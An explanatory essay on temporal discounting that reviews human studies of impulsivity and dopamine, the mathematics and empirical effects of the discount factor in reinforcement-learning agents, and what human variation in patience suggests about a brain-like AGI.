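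Studies of people are smaller and less consistent. Some of the best known test L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine. Early studies with few participants found that it made people more impulsive. In *Dopamine and Temporal Discounting*, Smith, Theis and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered trial (one with a plan published in advance) on 76 healthy people and found that L-DOPA made them slightly more patient. According to a press release on idw, a German science news service, it reduced impulsivity by about 20%. *Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making*, another placebo-controlled trial, tested 87 healthy adults and found no overall effect on impulsive choice.

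If the 20% refers to k, ln k falls by about 0.22, or 0.15 standard deviations. About ten such reductions in a row would match the tenfold difference between two fairly ordinary people.

Some researchers explain the conflicting results with an inverted U, in which both very low and very high dopamine make people impulsive, so the same drug could make one person more patient and another less. *Pharmacological Modulation of Temporal Discounting*, a systematic review of 19 studies in healthy people, reports some kind of U-shaped pattern for drugs that block dopamine receptors. The idea is appealing but hard to refute, because it can explain a result in either direction unless researchers know each person's starting dopamine level. In the trial of 87 adults, the effect on delay discounting depended on people's initial impulsivity, but only in the half of participants who weighed less. The 2025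 trial measured several indirect signs of dopamine level and found no good evidence that any of them predicted the drug's effect.

Differences in dopamine also don't seem to explain why some healthy people discount more steeply than others. *Individual Differences in Dopamine Are Associated with Reward Discounting in Clinical Groups* measured D2-like receptors in 144 adults with brain scans and found no relationship with discounting of delayed money. Its meta-analysis of 307 people also found little relationship in healthy adults. Lower dopamine function was associated with steeper discounting in people with addictions, but with shallower discounting in people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and ADHD.

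One reason for the muddle may be that k combines several steps of a decision. *A process model account of the role of dopamine in intertemporal choice* reanalysed an experiment with a D2 blocker that had seemed to have no effect. The reanalysis used people's choices and response times to separate the parts of the decision. The drug gave differences in reward size more weight, which favours waiting, but it also biased people toward the immediate reward at the start of the decision. Because these effects opposed each other, the drug changed how people decided but had little net effect on what they chose.

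### Damage to the frontal lobes

Brain damage can change discounting more than these drugs do. Castrellon and colleagues cite studies in which people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, including the orbitofrontal cortex, discounted money and food more steeply. Rats with damage to a similar area or to the nucleus accumbens also discounted more steeply.

*Mapping the brain atrophy mediating increased impatience for reward in frontotemporal dementia* studied people with a disease that gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes and often makes people impulsive and socially careless. The typical patient had a k of 0.12 for money and 0.21 for food, compared with 0.05 and 0.11 for healthy people. These differences are about as large as those between people with and without addictions.

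Healthy people's k for money ranged from about 0.001 to 0.35, but that of people with the disease ranged only from 0.035 to 0.18. Nobody with the disease was more impatient than the most impatient healthy person, but none were very patient. Patience over long delays may therefore depend on these parts of the brain, with people discounting steeply when their contribution is missing. This is only a suggestion, because a smaller group of patients would show a narrower range by chance.

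Stimulating the frontal lobes of healthy people has given mixed results. According to *Balancing Risk and Reward*, a 2025 review, magnetic pulses to the middle of the prefrontal cortex reduced discounting in one experiment and increased dopamine release in the striatum. In *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel*, a weak alternating current to the upper outer part raised ln k by 0.35 compared with fake stimulation, but the effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Brain scans of healthy people are also inconsistent. Keidel and colleagues found that results differ between studies on which areas are linked to steep discounting, and even on whether steep discounters have more or less tissue there.

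### Seconds and months

Almost all of the animal experiments, and the scanner experiment, used delays of seconds, while the MCQ asks about delays of a week to six months. Using results from one timescale to explain the other assumes that the brain handles both in the same way, and the arithmetic makes that doubtful.

Dopamine neurons do discount, as *Sense of agency and decision making* notes. They help an animal learn that a light or a sound predicts food a few seconds later. The longest horizon that Tanaka and colleagues looked for was a γ of 0.99 per 2.5-second step. A day has 34,560 such steps, so a learner with this γ would multiply the value of money due tomorrow by about 10^−151, treating it as worthless. To match a person for whom money loses half its value in 100 days, γ would have to be about 0.9999998 per step.

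Learning step by step over months would also need experience that nobody has, since no one waits 117 days for $55 over and over. A person reads the question, thinks about what the money would mean and answers within seconds. The brain may do this partly by imagining the future. In an experiment that the Oregon paper describes, reminding people of events planned for the day a later sum was due made them more patient, as picturing the future usually does. Activity in their prefrontal cortex and hippocampus also became more closely linked. Damage to the hippocampus makes it harder for people to imagine the future, and it makes rats discount more steeply.

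A drug could therefore change how strongly a sound predicts food ten seconds away, or how unpleasant it is to sit still, without changing people's answers to questions about rewards next month. Methylphenidate showed this pattern in children with ADHD, changing their choices only when they experienced the delays. Conversely, L-DOPA might make people more patient about money by making larger sums more attractive, without changing the γ of dopamine learning.

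Testing the same people on both kinds of choice would help show whether patience is one setting. Lempert and colleagues gave their 42 participants both a discounting task and the waiting task. L-DOPA had no overall effect on waiting, but in an exploratory analysis that controlled for age, it made people give up sooner. In the Cologne trial of 76 people, L-DOPA made them slightly more willing to choose later rewards. If both results hold up, the same drug can shift the two kinds of patience in opposite directions.

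## How much does an agent's patience change when a parameter changes slightly?

Nobody has found a single setting for patience in the brain, but most artificial agents that learn from rewards have one, the discount factor γ. (A few combine many discount factors, as the brain may do.) Researchers can change only γ and see what the agent does. A tiny change in γ can double how far an agent looks ahead without changing its choices, but another change of similar size can make a successful agent fail almost every time.

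### From discount factor to horizon

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. The total discounted value is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

because multiplying the sum S by γ removes its first term, so S − γS = 1. At γ = 0.99, the whole infinite future is worth as much as 100 rewards now, which is why the effective horizon is 100 steps. The same number comes out if each step carries a 1% chance that everything ends, since the agent can then expect 100 steps. The horizon isn't a cut-off. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one 300 steps away keeps 5%.

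The horizon grows faster and faster as γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.901 lengthens it by 1%, from 10 steps to 10.1. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.991 lengthens it by 11%, from 100 steps to 111. Raising γ from 0.999 to 0.9995, a change half as large, doubles it from 1,000 steps to 2,000. In general, the slope of 1/(1 − γ) is 1/(1 − γ)², the square of the horizon, so a small change in γ alters the horizon by a fraction of roughly

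horizon × change in γ

An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead is ten times as sensitive to a given change in γ as one that looks 100 steps ahead. With steps of 2.5 seconds, a γ of about 0.9999998 matches human patience about money, and raising it to 0.9999999 would double how far ahead the agent looks.

### What counts as a small change

Patience looks sensitive to small changes in these examples partly because of how the parameter is written. We can also write γ as e^(−ρ), where ρ is the rate at which value falls per step. When γ is close to 1, ρ is close to 1 − γ, so the horizon is about 1/ρ. Cutting ρ by 10% then lengthens the horizon by about 11%, whether it was a hundred steps or a million. The hyperbolic k behaves the same way, because the delay that halves a reward's value is 1/k.

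Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.991 cuts ρ by about 10%, and raising it from 0.999 to 0.9995 cuts ρ by half, although γ itself changes by only 0.1% and 0.05%. So if γ varies by a fixed amount, the horizons of very patient agents will differ greatly. If ρ or k varies by a fixed percentage, agents' horizons will differ by about the same percentage.

An agent's horizon in seconds also depends on the length of a step. If an agent acts every half second instead of every second and keeps γ at 0.99, its horizon shrinks from 100 seconds to 50. Keeping the 100-second horizon requires γ = √0.99, or about 0.995. A designer can also lengthen the horizon without changing γ, by treating every five steps as one and discounting once per group. In theory, this is similar to replacing γ with its fifth root. But *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues,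 2026) cites earlier work in which changing γ alone improved learning less than grouping steps did.

Mixing up the two ways of writing the parameter can reverse its meaning, because a higher γ makes an agent more patient if it discounts a reward i steps away by γ^i, but less patient if it discounts by e^(−γi). In *Dynamic Discounting in Decision-Making*, Martin and Jhala (2022) trained agents to play capture the flag, with small rewards for holding the flag and a large one for returning it to base. Agents that discounted by γ^i held the flag for an average of 545 steps and seldom returned it. Agents that discounted by e^(−γi) held it for an average of 251 steps and returned it more often. Martin and Jhala describe the first group as impulsive and the second as showing self-control.

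The paper lists γ as 0.99 or 0.95. If both formulas used those values, the supposedly impulsive agents had horizons of 100 or 20 steps, while the self-controlled ones valued a reward one step away at less than 40% of its full worth. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 would also have made the first group five times as patient and the second slightly less patient. Either the second group used other values of γ or its success came from something other than patience.

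### When a choice flips

An agent's horizon can change a lot without changing what it does. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 after 10 steps or a reward of 2 after 100 steps. The two are worth the same when γ^10 = 2γ^100, which gives

γ = (1/2)^(1/90) ≈ 0.9923

| γ | Horizon (steps) | Value of 1 after 10 steps | Value of 2 after 100 steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.01 | Smaller reward |
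| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.73 | Smaller reward |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.95 | 1.21 | Larger reward |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.81 | Larger reward |

In this choice, agents switch options when γ crosses 0.9923. An agent at 0.99 therefore chooses the same option as one at 0.95, although its horizon is five times as long. An agent at 0.995 chooses differently from the one at 0.99, with a horizon only twice as long. Raising γ further above 0.9923 doesn't change the choice, even though the horizon grows fastest there.

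Each choice of this kind has its own threshold. If the rewards are A₁ after D₁ steps and A₂ after D₂ steps, the agent's preference switches when its discount rate ρ equals ln(A₂/A₁)/(D₂ − D₁). A 10% change in ρ therefore flips only the choices whose thresholds lie between the old and new values. The MCQ's questions also have thresholds, spaced so far apart that a 10% change in a person's k has only about a one-in-ten chance of crossing one.

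The flip is also less dramatic than it looks, because the agent values the two rewards almost equally near the threshold. At γ = 0.992, the smaller reward is worth 0.92 to the agent and the larger one 0.90, so an agent whose estimates are a little noisy will often pick either. Over many such choices, the share in which it picks the larger reward changes gradually as γ crosses the threshold. A flip matters most when one choice determines many later ones, such as whether to spend a long time learning a skill.

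### Problems with many choices

Most agents face a chain of choices, each affecting which situations come next. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. If there are finitely many situations and actions, there are finitely many policies, and the best one can change only at a finite number of values of γ.

For any fixed policy, the values v of the situations satisfy

v = r + γPv

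where r lists the rewards and P the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. Solving these equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is then also such a ratio, so unless they are equal at every γ, they can be equal at only finitely many. Between those points, the better policy stays better. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, describe the result as a division of the range from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, each with one best policy.

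In 1962 David Blackwell proved that a single policy is best for every γ between some threshold and 1. Once an agent's γ is past that threshold, becoming more patient gives it no reason to act differently.

Making an agent more patient, by raising its discount factor γ, does not always push its choices steadily in one direction. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give an example in which an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or take 6 after one step and lose 8 after two. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. A very impatient agent takes the 1 because it gives the later 6 little weight. A moderately impatient agent takes the 6 because it discounts the loss more heavily than the gain, and a patient agent takes the 1 because the loss counts for more. (Their example also has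 a third option, which only ties with the first.) They show that even with two policies, the best one can switch back and forth any number of times, at any chosen values of γ.

They also calculate a γ that is guaranteed to be high enough for any problem of a given size. For a problem with three situations, no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, their formula requires a horizon of about 2 × 10^16 steps. The real threshold in such a small problem will usually be far lower, but finding it requires solving the problem.

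Blackwell's result doesn't extend to all agents. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs a problem in which the agent doesn't know the exact probabilities and prepares for the worst case. The best policy there keeps switching however close γ gets to 1. Pitera and Stettner point out that the simple proof of Blackwell's result also fails for agents that care about risk, because their best action in a given situation can change over time.

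*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell's idea to training reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. For any finite set of problems, the highest threshold in the set is a γ high enough for all of them. Adding a problem with a longer delay can raise that threshold, so an agent that keeps meeting new problems may never have a γ high enough for all of them.

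### Changing γ in artificial agents

Agents that plan with a known model of their task come closest to the mathematics because they have nothing to learn. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares planning agents that value only rewards with ones that also value information, on three tasks where an agent can gather information before committing. On two of the tasks, the two kinds behaved alike at γ = 0.9 and 0.95. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agents succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other, as they did without discounting. On the third task, both kinds succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

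One would expect this if two of the tasks have a threshold between 0.95 and 0.99 and the third has none in the range tested. The researchers call the change sharp, but they tested nothing between those two values, and the horizon grows fivefold over that interval.

γ affects how well a learning agent learns as well as what it aims for. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents learned to adjust another algorithm while it solved a puzzle. For one puzzle size, a run took about 150 steps under a good policy. The table shows the run time of the best policy the agents found, divided by the puzzle size. Lower is better, and the best possible score is 5.31.

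| γ | Horizon (steps) | Original rewards | Rewards with a constant subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.71 | 6.72 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6.44 | 5.44 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5.86 | 5.53 |
| 0.9998 | 5,000 | 5.51 | 5.61 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 5.50 | 5.63 |

With the original rewards, lengthening the horizon from 100 to 200 steps closed about half of the gap to the best possible score. Going from 5,000 steps to an unlimited horizon made almost no difference, presumably because 5,000 steps was already many times longer than a whole run.

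The researchers also tried subtracting a constant from every reward, which encourages the agent to explore. The best γ was then 0.99, and higher values made learning much less stable. They suspect this happens because the subtracted constant adds up over the horizon. A shift of −3 per step comes to −300 at γ = 0.99 and −15,000 at 0.9998. But they found that updates to the agent's network were similar in size at 0.99 and at higher values, so this explanation is incomplete.

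Dutenhefner and colleagues found much larger effects when they trained simulated robots on recorded movements and tested how often the robots reached distant places in a maze. These are three of their results.

| Robot and recordings | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, short routes to join together | 85.6% | 60.2% | 0.1% |
| Four-legged, exploratory movements | 65.9% | 87.0% | 50.8% |
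| Humanoid, short routes to join together | 10.0% | 61.2% | 67.5% |

Doubling the horizon from 100 steps to 200 ruined the performance of the four-legged robot in the first row and slightly improved the humanoid's. The middle figure in the first row had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across eight training runs that differed only in their random starting points, so luck mattered a great deal at that γ.

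Patience alone probably didn't cause the collapse. In this method, γ also determined how many steps the agent bundled together during training. At γ = 0.995 the average bundle was 200 steps, as long as the recordings in the first row, so many bundles were cut short. Dutenhefner and colleagues say this may explain part of the drop.

Other agents hardly respond to γ. In *Planning or Learning* (2026), an agent that scheduled maintenance learned never to do any, and raising γ to 0.999 barely changed its behavior. A higher γ extends the horizon in principle, but it can't correct an agent whose learning has settled on a bad policy. In *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents* (2023), two kinds of agent learned to hedge financial risk with γ between 0.95 and 0.999. One kind's results varied no more than they would by chance, while the other's changed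 noticeably.

*The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents playing Atari games improved at every γ tested when they collected experience from more copies of a game at once. This conclusion was robust to changes in γ, but γ may still have affected the scores.

An agent's behavior sometimes changes gradually with its discount factor, γ. *Learning to Explore* (2026) trained agents built on language models with γ between 0.5 and 1. The average number of steps they took before finishing a task rose steadily with γ, and near 1 they explored for too long. In *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025), agents built formulas for predicting share prices. A γ below 1 made them stop early with shorter formulas, and they did best at γ = 1. The best γ can also depend on how the agent explores. In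 *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a higher γ worked better when the agent's actions contained a lot of random noise, and a lower γ worked better when they contained little.

### Why a lower γ can help

Looking far ahead is useful only if an agent's predictions are good, so even an agent that should care about the distant future may not do best with a γ close to 1. Suppose a plan succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any step, and the true chance of getting through each step is 99%, but the agent estimates it at 99.5%. Over 10 steps, the agent overestimates the plan's chance of success by 5%. Over 100 steps, it estimates a 61% chance when the true chance is 37%, an overestimate of 66%. A lower γ gives these distant, unreliable predictions less weight.

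At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so an agent that knows the rewards can choose well even if it is wrong about everything that follows. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on how the world works, so an agent with little data can more easily pick the wrong one.

In 2015, Jiang and colleagues turned this into a bound on how much an agent loses by planning with an inaccurate model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes their result that an intermediate γ works best and that the best γ rises as the model becomes more accurate. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best γ also rose when agents had more data or reliable prior knowledge. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the theory to agents that can't see everything relevant to their choices.

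*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats a low γ as a regularizer, which keeps a learner from overfitting limited data. It reports that a low γ can improve an agent's final performance as well as its speed of learning, though it does harm in other settings. A low γ also makes an agent short-sighted. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that an agent can find the best policy for its own γ and still do worse than one that looks far enough ahead.

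A high γ can also shrink the signal an agent learns from. In *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents searched for promising solar-cell materials, and each reward was the improvement over the previous material. Three algorithms did little better than random choice with γ = 0.99, and all three improved substantially with γ = 0.

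In this task, choosing a good material raises the current reward but lowers the next one by the same amount, because the next material is compared with a better one. The learning signal for choosing a material is roughly its advantage over the average material multiplied by 1 − γ, so the signal at γ = 0.99 is a hundredth as strong as at γ = 0. The researchers don't claim to have shown that this is the cause, since several other training details also affect learning.

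Practising on distant goals can even make an agent worse at near ones. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained simulated robots on recorded movements, using γ to set how far ahead the practice goals lay, then tested them only on nearby goals. Practising on distant goals made the robots that learned by imitation do much worse, and those that learned from rewards somewhat worse. Zhou and colleagues explain that a distant goal reveals little about what to do next. If a robot has to place three objects, up to six orders lead to the same final arrangement, so the robot can't infer from the arrangement which object to pick up first.

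Researchers often choose the γ used to train an agent for reasons other than how much the future should matter. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents with neural networks usually learn more stably with γ below 1, even when their task involves no discounting. Two agents with the same task may also need different values of γ because one has more experience or a better model of the world.

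## What does human variation imply about the patience of a brain-like AGI?

Most of the artificial agents above have a discount factor that a researcher chose. A brain-like AGI might not have one, because nobody knows whether the brain does. Its patience would depend on how a brain values distant outcomes, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a detailed proposal for how that works. *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first post in his series, defines brain-like AGI only by its broad design and leaves the settings open, so such an AGI's patience need not match any human's.

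### How a distant payoff can be attractive now

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, can do little at birth and builds a model of the world from experience. Genes fix most of the steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It reacts to things like pain, hunger and the taste of sugar, but has no concept of something like a pension. Its reactions train the learning subsystem.

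The cortex keeps producing thoughts, which for Byrnes include plans, intentions and memories. Circuits he calls Thought Assessors predict how the steering subsystem will react to each thought. There may be hundreds, each predicting a different reaction, such as salivating or crying. One predicts the thought's valence, which is how good or bad it is overall. The steering subsystem can accept that prediction or override it, for instance because the person is in pain. A thought with a high valence persists and can cause movement, while one with a low valence soon gives way to another.

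In standard reward learning, the value of a distant payoff passes back one step at a time. But in Byrnes's account, "I'll go to the gym so that I get fit" is a single thought that contains both the effort and the payoff, and the brain values it as a whole. Suppose the effort contributes −3 and being fit would contribute +10 if it were immediate. If the delayed payoff counts for 40% of its full value, the total is +1 and the person goes. If it counts for 20%, the total is −1 and the person thinks of something else.

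Byrnes explains longer plans with the example of wanting a cake again two years after eating it. Daydreams about a cake sometimes lead to plans, plans to orders, and orders to eating. Over a lifetime, the Thought Assessors learn this general sequence and assign some of the cake's value to every stage, with more for later stages. Moving from a daydream to a workable plan therefore raises the valence, so the person tends to continue until the cake arrives. If this is right, someone whose plans usually fail should learn to give plans a low valence, and would look like a steep discounter.

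If a brain reaches distant rewards through short chains of thoughts, the value it gives them would not be extremely sensitive to small changes in discounting, as it is for a learner with many short steps and a γ close to 1. The same would be true of an AGI that worked this way. A learner with steps of 2.5 seconds takes about 3.5 million steps in 100 days, so if its γ falls by 0.1%, the value of a reward 100 days away falls to about 10^−1,502 of what it was. A plan such as saving up for a house might take only five thoughts to run through. If the value that passes from each thought to the next falls by 0.1%, the plan loses only 0.5% of its value.

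An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes some evidence that the brain is divided into two subsystems. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which is what one would expect if evolution put most of its species-specific detail there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain may train many separate predictors. But the essay also calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and none of this evidence concerns patience. The theory bears on AI only if AGI resembles the brain. Byrnes expects that it will, while many AI researchers think large enough language models would not need such a design.

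### Where a patience setting could be

Byrnes has remarked that the brain probably has an adjustable parameter related to time discounting, though it works somewhat differently from the one in ordinary reinforcement learning. He adds that humans may be innately more patient than other animals, because smarter animals make plans that are more likely to work out. Both are passing remarks, and he offers no measurements to support them.

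Several quantities in a brain like this could pass for a patience parameter:

- How far back learning reaches. If salt water enters an animal's mouth, everything it did in the last half second might come to predict salt.
- How fast predictions spread back along a chain. If a button releases a lever and the lever delivers salt water, the animal may quickly learn to expect salt from the lever, and only slowly from the button.
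- How much weight a trained brain gives to an outcome that a thought places far ahead.

Patience in the ordinary sense is only the weight an agent gives to distant outcomes. But if an agent's learning links outcomes only with recent actions, it may never connect an action with its delayed result. It would then look impatient, even if it gave that result full weight once it knew about it.

How far back learning reaches also depends on the kind of experience. A person who feels sick develops an aversion to what they tasted a few hours earlier, not a few seconds or a few days earlier. Byrnes cites evidence that neurons in the cortex's taste area stay in a special chemical state for several hours after firing, which would mark them for this kind of learning. An AGI that copied the brain closely could therefore have many settings for how far back its learning reaches.

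Byrnes suggests that hyperbolic discounting could be an unavoidable systematic error rather than an adjustable setting. He points out that a model of the whole world is enormous and that there may be only a few efficient ways to query it, so some errors may be built into any workable method. If hyperbolic discounting is one of them, designers could not remove it from an AGI's source code. They would have to teach the AGI about it, as people learn about their own biases from books.

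Gabaix and Laibson's noisy-forecast formula gives a rough idea of the size of such effects. Because k is proportional to the variance of the noise, it rises by 21% if the typical forecasting error grows by 10%, and falls by three quarters if that error halves. On this view, an AGI that forecast much better than people would be much more patient, even if it cared no more about the future than they do.

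### The argument from human variation

People seem to be a natural experiment in how much patience varies between brains of the same design, which suggests the following argument:

1. People share one brain architecture.
2. Their patience differs widely.
3. Part of the difference is genetic.
4. So modest differences in the brain's parameters produce large differences in patience.
5. A brain-like AGI would be equally sensitive to its parameters.

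The claim about a shared architecture is true of the broad design, which is also the level at which Byrnes defines brain-like AGI. Fairly ordinary people do differ about tenfold in patience, even after a correction for noise. The weak point is the word "modest", because sensitivity is the change in patience divided by the change in the parameter that caused it, and studies of people have measured only the change in patience.

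Suppose that patience depends on a single parameter and that k differs 4.5-fold between people. If the parameter typically differs by about 10%, then ln k changes about 15 times as fast as the logarithm of the parameter, so patience is extremely sensitive to it. If the parameter also differs 4.5-fold, k changes in proportion to it, and a designer who sets the parameter correctly to within 10% will get k right to within about 10%. The spread of k in the population is the same in both cases.

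### How much of the spread could come from settings

With a standard deviation (SD) of 1.5 for ln k, a one-SD difference multiplies k by e^1.5, or about 4.5. But measured k reflects noise, how well a person understands the questions and whether they need cash this week, as well as preference. The table shows how the one-SD difference shrinks when we count only the reliable or heritable part of the variation. It uses a test-retest correlation of 0.7, a heritability of 45% from the twin studies and the SNP heritability of 9.85% that Thorpe and colleagues found.

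| Variation counted | Share of the variance | SD of ln k | One SD multiplies k by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measured differences | 100% | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| Persistent differences | 70% | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Genetic differences (twin studies) | 45% | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| Common genetic variants only | 10% | 0.47 | 1.6 |

The genetic rows leave out the effects of upbringing and experience, which can produce real differences in patience. These rows still matter most for the argument because genes come closest to being the settings a brain starts with. The figure in the last row is probably too low because it misses rare variants.

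Even the genetic share may have little to do with discounting itself. In Byrnes's account, genes also determine a person's innate rewards, which may vary in strength from person to person. He describes someone who feels sick while ordering a cake for next week. The thought of cake is unpleasant now, so they may place the order because they like to think of themselves as sensible and far-sighted. Someone with a strong innate drive to be admired might find that self-image especially attractive, and might save more money for the same reason. They would have a low k, and their relatives might too, even though their brains handled delay like everyone else's.

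Genes can also act through other people. Byrnes's essay *Heritability* repeats a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks. A society mistreats red-haired children, who then do badly on IQ tests, so genes for red hair would look like genes for intelligence. A variant associated with k might likewise change how teachers treat a child, and so how much money that child has as an adult when a researcher offers $54 today.

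An AGI's designers would specify its rewards and its discount parameter separately, so it matters which one makes it impatient. An AGI might take every quick reward because nothing that takes years appeals to it. Changing its discount parameter would then do little, since it would have no distant reward to discount.

### A hundred small factors

Patience could be sensitive to the brain's parameters as a whole without being sensitive to any one of them. Suppose ln k has an SD of 1.5 and is the sum of 100 independent factors that vary equally. Each factor then has a variance of 1.5²/100 = 0.0225 and an SD of 0.15, so raising a single factor by one SD multiplies k by e^0.15, an increase of about 16%. With n factors, the SD of each is 1.5/√n.

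| Number of equal factors | SD of each in ln k | One SD in one factor multiplies k by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

A 16% change would shorten a halving delay from 100 days to 86. If the brain is like this, a designer who gets one setting slightly wrong would change the AGI's patience only a little.

Nobody knows the right number of factors. The genetic studies found that even the strongest common variant changes k by only a few percent, but this doesn't show that the bottom of the table is right, because thousands of variants could all act on one chemical system. Patience would then depend on many genes but only one brain parameter.

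The calculation also assumes the factors vary independently. If a designer gets each of the 100 factors wrong by one SD in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and k typically ends up about 4.5 times too high or too low. If all 100 are off by only a tenth of an SD in the direction of impatience, ln k rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.5, and k is again about 4.5 times too high. If all are off by a full SD in the same direction, k is wrong by a factor of e^15, or about three million. Reproduction shuffles human genes, so almost nobody has every factor shifted in the same direction. But a designer's mistaken assumption, such as the wrong length for a time step, could shift many of them in the same direction.

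The effects of these factors may not simply add up, either. In *Heritability*, Byrnes distinguishes traits such as height from personality and mental health, where he attributes most of the gap between twin and DNA-based estimates to genes whose effects depend on one another. If discounting works this way, the 16% is only an average over human brains. The same change might double k in one brain and do nothing in another, so the average may not apply to an AGI, whose other settings would match no human's.

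### Outside the human range

Studying people can show only how patience varies across the parameter settings that natural selection has allowed. Ancestors who ignored hunger for the sake of a distant goal, or who could not wait for anything, would have left few descendants. Within the surviving range, k may respond smoothly to each parameter. Nobody knows what happens outside that range, and an engineer could easily choose a parameter value there.

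A discount rate might not apply to a brain-like AGI at all. Byrnes, who stresses that he is no expert on mania or depression, suggests that if the signal that grades thoughts got stuck at its highest value, every plan would seem excellent and the person would be in something like a manic episode. If it got stuck at its lowest, every thought would seem terrible, as in severe depression. No value of k would describe an agent that approves every plan, whether its payoff comes tomorrow or in ten years.

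An AGI might also be more sensitive to parameter changes than people are, because evolution has had time to make brains robust. Many biological systems compensate for disturbances. For example, a neuron that receives too much of a chemical signal often becomes less responsive to it. If such compensation hides part of each parameter's effect in people, a system without it would react more strongly to the same change. But an AGI could also be less sensitive than people, since engineers can build in compensation of their own.

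Comparing species would give a wider range of patience than comparing people. Byrnes thinks all mammals and, to a lesser extent, all vertebrates share the same two-part design. If so, and if humans really are innately more patient than other species, evolution has changed patience a lot without changing the design. But a rat also differs from a person in its world-model and rewards, so the comparison can't show which parameter made the difference.

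### What designers can control

Designers can choose an AGI's parameters, test the result and choose again, whereas a person gets theirs by chance. High sensitivity would then be partly an advantage, because a small adjustment would be enough to correct a mistake. It would also not make copies of one AGI differ as people do, because the copies would start with identical settings and memories. Even identical twins have slightly different DNA, with about 360 new mutations separating the average pair in one study that Byrnes cites, and they have different friends and different luck. Copies of an AGI would also diverge once they began to learn different things.

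Copies of an AGI with identical settings would also make identical mistakes. An extremely impatient person is surrounded by more patient people, who can have a moderating influence. If every copy of an AGI discounted too steeply, the copies could not moderate one another in this way.

Tests would be most reliable for short delays, because nobody can wait ten years to see whether an AGI sticks to a ten-year plan before deciding whether to use it. Testers can ask it to choose between imaginary rewards, as the MCQ does, but its answers may not match what it does when it has to wait, just as people's don't always.

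How easily designers could correct a mistake in an AGI's patience depends on where that patience comes from. Byrnes points out that if the steering subsystem combines its drives by a simple formula, such as a weighted average, designers could change the weights and the AGI's long-term plans would change at once. If patience came from such a weight, designers could correct it just as quickly. By contrast, an agent that plays Atari games without a model of the world changes its behaviour only gradually when its rewards change.

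Patience may instead depend on what the Thought Assessors have learned, which comes much more from experience than from facts. Byrnes, for example, knows that cocaine would produce intense feelings, but he has never taken it and the idea hardly attracts him. Similarly, an AGI might know that a ten-year project would succeed but give it little weight because it had never experienced that kind of payoff. To change its patience, designers would then need to change its experience, and copies with different experiences could end up with different patience.

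The AGI might also alter its own patience. An exponential discounter has no reason to do so, however impatient it is, because becoming more patient would lead it to give up the early results that it now values most. A hyperbolic discounter does have a reason, because it can foresee that its preferences will reverse, and it does better by its present standards if it commits its later self to its current plans. Byrnes expects AGIs to resolve conflicts between their preferences as they notice them, as thoughtful people tend to do. Their discounting might then become more consistent over time, though they would not necessarily become more patient.

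### An experiment that would test the argument

People who expect patience to be sensitive to small parameter changes can fairly argue that the brain's broad design doesn't fix it, so building an AGI on the same principles would not by itself give it ordinary human patience. Skeptics can fairly reply that nobody has traced the differences between people to small changes in any parameter. Both claims can be true, and further surveys of people would do little to show how sensitive patience is to each parameter, because researchers can't change a person's parameters one at a time.

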